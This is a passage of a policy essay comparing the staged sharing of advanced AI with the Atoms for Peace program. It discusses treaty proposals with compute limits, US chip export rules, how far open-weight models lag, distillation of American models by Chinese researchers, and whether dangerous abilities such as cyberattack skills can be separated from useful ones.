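Like the IAEA, Belfield's agency would both promote research and access and develop and monitor safeguards. Countries that did not comply could not import the most advanced chips. To enforce this, governments would first give each chip a unique identity and list it in a registry. They would then track who held the chips, audit them at random and eventually add security features to the hardware. Belfield thinks this is feasible because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

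The agency would test models first and hold trial inspections of data centers last, much as the IAEA began with small reactors. Ho and colleagues outline separate institutions for spreading AI and for setting and monitoring standards. Separating these roles could avoid a conflict of interest like the one at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted the use of nuclear technology and judged the risks of releasing it.

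Wasil and colleagues find support for both halves of such an agency in earlier treaties. The IAEA and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons both help members with peaceful uses, which gives countries a reason to join. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal inspections, and a secret Soviet program went undetected until defectors exposed it.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whose preamble follows that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar everyone, including its leading members, from building superintelligence. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, or 20 times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

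Members would also have to locate their AI chips and move any group larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would need roughly a week to reach the lower limit and roughly two years to reach the upper one. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore train a small model illegally but would need a long time to train a large one.

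The treaty also restricts some research, because better methods could produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. It is the only one of these three proposals that directly bans developing certain knowledge, which makes it closer to the secrecy law of 1946 than to Atoms for Peace. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this ban.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would initially form the council that runs the agreement, so relaxing it would presumably depend on them. The plan has stages, but they gradually tighten restrictions until the full halt is in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would give up useful capabilities and the American lead in AI, and that governments lack the political will to adopt it.

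A blog series that Hatz co-wrote suggests the opposite default, using "if-then commitments" that would let developers continue until a test showed that a model had crossed an agreed threshold for dangerous capabilities. Countries would not need to decide in advance when to reopen a closed field, but they would have to agree on the thresholds and trust the tests.

### American export policy

No government has adopted any of these plans. The United States does control exports of AI chips, and it has expanded those controls since October 2022, mainly to limit what Chinese companies can train.

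In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and controlled certain model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That month the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping tiers, while treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better and cracking down harder on smuggling.

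The government formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It has also restricted access to particular models. By 30 June 2026 it had lifted its limits on two Anthropic models after a national security review, according to Brittany Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Fox Business, 2026).

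The November rule dealt mainly with a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips might still rent them in another country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center providing significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule covers data centers anywhere in the world, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the limits as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries.

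The rule defines "significant" by total processing performance, and the threshold is about 760 H100s, far above the 16 in the draft treaty. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. So the United States still treats groups of countries differently, although it has dropped the formal worldwide tiers.

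The US government is also trying to sell more AI abroad. President Trump ordered an export program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to the law firm Steptoe. The program supports groups of companies offering "full-stack" packages of chips, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. It had received 78 proposals by the end of the application period in June 2026. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) says successful groups may get government financing, faster export licensing, and help from American diplomats and officials.

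In November the department chose its first 33 groups, one of which includes Salesforce, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Under an executive order, the American government now uses "Super Intelligence" ("SI") in place of "artificial intelligence". Applications for help with specific export opportunities were due to open on 30 November, the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社, 2026) reported in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*.

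It is uncertain how much this program will open. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued that the government should use the program as a tool of economic policy abroad, not to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. If the program only speeds up approval of such deals, it will mostly change the speed of exports.

The conditions the United States sets on chip exports are clearer in its deal with Qatar. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department agreed on 23 November to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. A third could go to Qatar's national AI company and the rest to data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. The deal sets rules for physical security, remote access and customer identity checks, and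 the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

The announced terms cover who can use the chips but do not mention the safety standards that O'Keefe and Belfield would both require for models trained on them. The deal is closer in form to the American reactor agreements of 1955. The US government negotiates with one buyer at a time and checks compliance itself, through a department that also promotes the exports.

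## Does a staged opening of AI carry the same risk?

Most of the ways Atoms for Peace helped weapons programs have a counterpart in AI, and some work faster there. The largest difference is what a supplier can withhold. India needed a separate plant to extract plutonium from its used fuel, and suppliers could have refused to help with it. A general AI model may contain both useful and dangerous abilities, so releasing the model releases both.

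### Trained people and published methods

Indian engineers gained reactor experience on Apsara and CIRUS and later used it to make plutonium for a bomb. AI skills transfer even more easily. An engineer who has adapted a model to find tumors in scans can adapt one to find vehicles in drone footage, using different data and much the same code. The security scholars Kahn and Horowitz write in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that more physics doctorates also make it easier for a country to acquire weapons of mass destruction, yet "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons." That describes policy fairly, but American-trained staff still did important work on Pakistan's bomb.

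Training people may matter less for the spread of AI than it did for the spread of bombs, because a finished model contains much of its makers' skill. Chinese technicians had to stay in Pakistan until the enrichment plant worked. Someone who downloads a model and has suitable chips can start using it within days, and can ask the model for help when something goes wrong.

The chemistry of Purex was in libraries from 1955, but India still took about five years to build a plant that used it. Published model weights are closer to the finished plant than to the chemistry, and they are as hard to withdraw as the chemistry was. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explain in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model.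 Users can also remove the model's original safeguards.

Copying weights costs almost nothing. The weights of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, and a gigabit connection can transfer that much in about three hours. Running the model is harder. Holding the weights in memory takes about 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 80 gigabytes each, which is slightly more than the 16 that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored. But people can rent chips, and the number needed for the same result falls each year.

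The AI policy researcher Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, thinks the falling cost of AI abilities makes a permanent ban on spreading dangerous AI unworkable. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium and enrichment needed for a small bomb kept dropping. Governments would at first have to watch a few enrichment plants, and eventually anyone with enough land, since soil contains a little uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop that way, but the cost of any fixed level of AI ability does fall quickly. In AISI's tests, a long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. An attempt with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released less than seven months later, got equally far for an estimated $46.

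Nuclear inspectors can work with a fixed figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium because the physics does not change. PRCP (2024), a research center in Prague, points out that an equivalent figure for computing power "will always be a moving target" because better algorithms keep lowering it.

### Rival suppliers

In 1955 France's plan to publish its reprocessing method pushed the United States and Britain to publish theirs. AI developers face similar pressure because open-weight models are close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching its score and its weights becoming public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. On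 3 December Kimi still led the open models, with a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

Other measurements give longer delays. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4. The gap looks larger on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main index in October so that 60 per cent of it used private tests or hidden answers, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. Developers probably fit their models to the public tests, intentionally or not.

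So the delay is between two and ten months, plus whatever lead the laboratories have in models they keep private. That is short compared with the four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet test. Developers who catch up in AI can also release their models to everyone, which the Soviet Union did not do with its bomb.

An exclusive phase could remove this pressure only if Chinese companies joined it or stopped work too. A partnership limited at first to American allies, as Belfield proposes, would leave Moonshot free to keep publishing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the same point about controls in general. When countries act alone, they leave gaps between their rules, which people use to get around the controls.

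Rivals sometimes show restraint. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. But Artificial Analysis listed the weights as released by 27 October, so the delay lasted three months at most.

### Supplied tools and vague promises

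Chinese military researchers have used American AI models in a way their suppliers did not intend, as India did with the CIRUS reactor. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on more than 80 papers and patents. Researchers in one military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit wanted help with sensitive source code but considered foreign models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run entirely inside military networks.

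OpenAI could in principle have cut these users off, which Canada could not do with a reactor already running. But by then the researchers had the answers, and the model they trained would keep working. A developer has no way to recover answers from its users, whereas Washington could require recipients of nuclear fuel to send it away after use.

Distillation of this kind can take so few questions that a large developer could easily overlook them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also from Reuters, describes a 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from Alibaba.

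Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3 by distillation. Both governments and companies have an interest in the answer, since Washington wants grounds for tighter controls and Chinese companies want credit for their work.

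One result suggests that distillation has limits. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed leaders by Raschka's measure, but CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, found a larger gap on a test of exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3 scored only 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged about 76 per cent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may be because distillation does not carry over every skill. If that is right, a developer that offers only access can keep some dangerous abilities to itself for a while, though rivals may reach them by other means.

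Suppliers can lose control of physical equipment too. Smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips past American export controls. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes lighter restrictions on chips that manufacturers can protect against smuggling and misuse. Suppliers had no such option for the CIRUS reactor, which made plutonium regardless of what its operators intended.

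India promised to use that reactor for "peaceful purposes only", but the two governments never agreed on what "peaceful" meant. The meaning of "theft" is similarly unsettled in the distillation dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials told Chinese regulators that collecting such answers could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. Both governments can therefore oppose theft and still disagree about almost every case.

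An AI agreement that allowed only "civilian use" or "medical research" would have the same weakness. The United States remedied this in the nuclear case by writing down what counted as a breach and what the consequences would be, but only after the Indian test.

### Does civilian use expose secret work?

Miller argued that nuclear power stations restrain governments partly because they attract suspicion. A country that orders a power reactor stands out. Civilian AI attracts much less suspicion because hospitals, banks and schools almost everywhere use it, so an intelligence agency learns little from seeing a country use it.

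Toner notes that a cluster for training frontier models may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines such a site needs. But nobody can tell from outside what the chips are computing. Without access to a data center's records, inspectors would have no hint comparable to the short fuel cycle at CIRUS.

A developer that provides access can at least watch how people use its model. Even so, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data, although Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, learned of such cases because the researchers had published their work. Laboratories that keep their work secret would be much harder to find.

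The other restraint Miller described, dependence on a foreign supplier, works better for AI. A country whose hospitals rely on a foreign company's model could lose it suddenly, much as Taiwan could have lost its reactor fuel. But once a country has the weights and enough chips of its own, the supplier can no longer threaten to cut it off.

### No separate plant

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that AI has no step like plutonium separation that divides peaceful uses from harmful ones. They write that the same system that helps scientists make new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

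Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that anyone can download. American and British government testers judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Someone would still have to direct the model and give it initial access to the network.

For the next version, K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

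| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the older model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Further training had added about 57 points, and the removal reversed fewer than 10 of them, about a sixth. This makes it less likely that a developer could filter out hacking the way a reactor exporter could leave out a separation plant.

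The figures can also be read more favorably. The released model fails on 19 per cent of the tasks and the unfiltered one on 9.5 per cent, so the cuts doubled the failure rate and put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model. Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, and on this test it succeeded. But if every developer follows that standard, the least careful developer sets the limit for all of them.

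The removal probably achieved so little because most of the skill came from elsewhere. Writing software well requires understanding how programs go wrong, which also helps in attacking them. Filtering may work better for dangerous knowledge that has less to do with ordinary work.

### Weights for medical research, beside CIRUS

Suppose a friendly government asks for help with medical research. A leading developer gives it the weights of a strong general model, enough chips to run the model, and a year's training for the country's scientists. The government promises to use them only for medical research. The table compares this invented case with what happened in India.

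| | CIRUS | Medical AI (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What the state still needs to do harm | A separation plant, which took about five years, and a bomb design | For a cyberattack, a way into the target. For a biological weapon, materials, a laboratory and skilled people |
| What limits the amount | Reactor power, which allowed one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year | The number of chips; copies of the weights are almost free |
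| Signs of misuse | Short fuel cycles, a separation plant, no more plutonium figures | Hardly any, unless the supplier can see the computers' records |
| What the supplier can stop | New fuel, spare parts and advice | New versions, more chips and advice |
| What refusal would have achieved | A delay of perhaps five to ten years | A delay of months, if a similar open-weight model is on its way |

The state in this example breaks its promise just by asking the model different questions. A defense laboratory could copy the weights overnight, and the health ministry that signed the agreement might never know. India's suppliers, by contrast, had years of warning, although they did little in response.

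Some of the protection against nuclear weapons also exists for biological weapons, because making one takes physical work and governments can control the materials and services required. Toner gives the example of rules for screening synthetic DNA orders. A cyberattack needs no such physical step, so the fact that AI has no equivalent of a separation plant matters most for harm done entirely through computers.

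The bottom row of the table favors the supplier. If the state could download a similar model within ten months anyway, the gift speeds it up by less than a year. But this holds only while someone else keeps publishing models. If an exclusive phase had kept everyone else out, the first release of weights could give recipients several years of progress at once, which would make the first step of the opening more dangerous.

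The developer could also offer less at first, starting with a model that can only read scans. This would be the closest counterpart to a small teaching reactor, since it has few other uses. The developer could then offer monitored access to the general model. Chatham House recommends controls of this kind on who may query a model, what they may ask, and at what scale. Monitored access would meet many research needs, although some hospitals would refuse to send patient records abroad. The developer would release the weights last, if at all.

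### Objections to the nuclear comparison

In a series of posts on what Atoms for Peace means for AI, Prasad and Hatz doubt that its bargain would transfer well. An agreement that trades benefits for restraint has to specify what the recipient may not have, and AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent. They add that verifying the safety of an advanced model is currently very difficult. A supplier therefore cannot be sure that it is sharing only the harmless part of the technology.

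In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay for a research center in Aachen, the historian Röhrlich answers this kind of argument by pointing out that nuclear technology had no clear line either. Röhrlich argues that most proliferation crises centered on disagreements about where the line was, and that governments settled it through political, legal and technical bargaining.

Enrichment to bomb grade and reprocessing have both had civilian uses, though Klyman and Piliero describe them as having no peaceful purpose. The United States exported 90 per cent enriched fuel for research reactors, and Japan built reprocessing plants for its power program. India even described a nuclear explosion as peaceful.

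Röhrlich is right about the history, but the nuclear negotiators had something definite to bargain over. Laboratories in Vienna and Bombay would get the same figure for the enrichment of a uranium sample, even if their governments disagreed about what should follow from it. Measurements of AI depend heavily on the choice of test, as Artificial Analysis found when its gap went from 3 points to 12. Governments could still agree on a threshold, perhaps a score on a set of secret tests, but they would have to keep revising both the tests and the score.

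Kahn and Horowitz reject the nuclear framework altogether. They call nuclear export controls a cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They think AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Kahn and Horowitz also argue that even one old-fashioned nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while AI's advantages come gradually. They would rather rely on bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as drug and aviation regulators.

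Their argument about degrees implies that a supplier can release a little more at a time and stop if something goes wrong. But it also implies that there may be no single event like the 1974 test to show that something has gone wrong. Participants in a discussion that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarized considered the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons fairly well understood, and those of AI uncertain, changing, and spread across military and civilian life.

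CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, is more confident about controlling advanced chips. It points out that 32 countries operate nuclear power plants but only nine have nuclear weapons, and thinks governments could achieve something similar with chip controls. This comparison overstates what export controls achieved, since many countries with nuclear power plants never wanted a bomb.

They do show that governments can forgo a dangerous capability within their reach. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* quotes Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, who wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making nuclear weapons once it was able to. Many have resisted since. But governments have alliances, trade and reputations to lose. A criminal group that downloads a model may have none of these, and with enough downloads even a tiny share of hostile users is a problem.

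Toner distinguishes between limiting how many organizations build the most advanced models and stopping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, from spreading. Controls on chips can do the first, because building those models takes enormous clusters, but they cannot stop a fixed ability from spreading as it gets cheaper. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reaches a similar view by comparing AI with four earlier technologies. Vermeer suggests that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that requires large resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor, while the rules for genetic engineering may be a better model for AI that is dangerous but easy to get. The nuclear comparison therefore fits an exclusive phase fairly well, but the opening after it much less well.

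### The costs of withholding

Some people think holding AI back would do more harm than sharing it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium has released a national model along with its data and code. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, stresses that these groups own their models and did not need anyone's permission.

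The Māori and cassava models do narrow jobs, and a staged opening could allow models like them from the start, so they are weak evidence for releasing the weights of the most capable general models. AISI, which has serious concerns about misuse, lists benefits that apply to large models too. Users can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work, and no provider can change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires the weights.

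These benefits come from independence, which also makes misuse hard to stop. Nehru and Bhabha wanted "freedom of action" from their suppliers for partly similar reasons. A recipient of AI may have no hidden purpose and want to own its model because it fears losing access in a political quarrel.

Withholding technology also has political drawbacks. Hatz reports the criticism that plans run by a club of advanced states would divide the world much as the nuclear rules did. Opening a technology can also help create the institutions that later contain its danger. Vermeer thinks Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons but accepts that it produced much of the system that now restrains that spread.

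Toner would treat the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" in which society prepares for it, rather than impose a permanent ban, which would mean watching more and more people. Operators of power grids and other essential systems could improve their security, and developers could build the newest models into defensive software. For biological threats, governments could stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Delay is still useful because it gives people longer to prepare.

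One reason to think a staged opening of AI could go better than Atoms for Peace is that a software company can repair a flaw before freely available models are able to find it. Those in charge could let defenders use a new ability first, and release it more widely only after the defenders had repaired the worst weaknesses. Nuclear suppliers had no good equivalent. No preparation between 1955 and 1974 could have made an Indian bomb harmless, so delay mainly gave diplomats more time.

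The time available is currently short. AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. A hospital or a small water company may need longer than that to replace a vulnerable system. Toner acknowledges that very rapid progress could leave too little time for the plan to work. An exclusive phase could allow more time, provided it also covered the companies now publishing the best open models.
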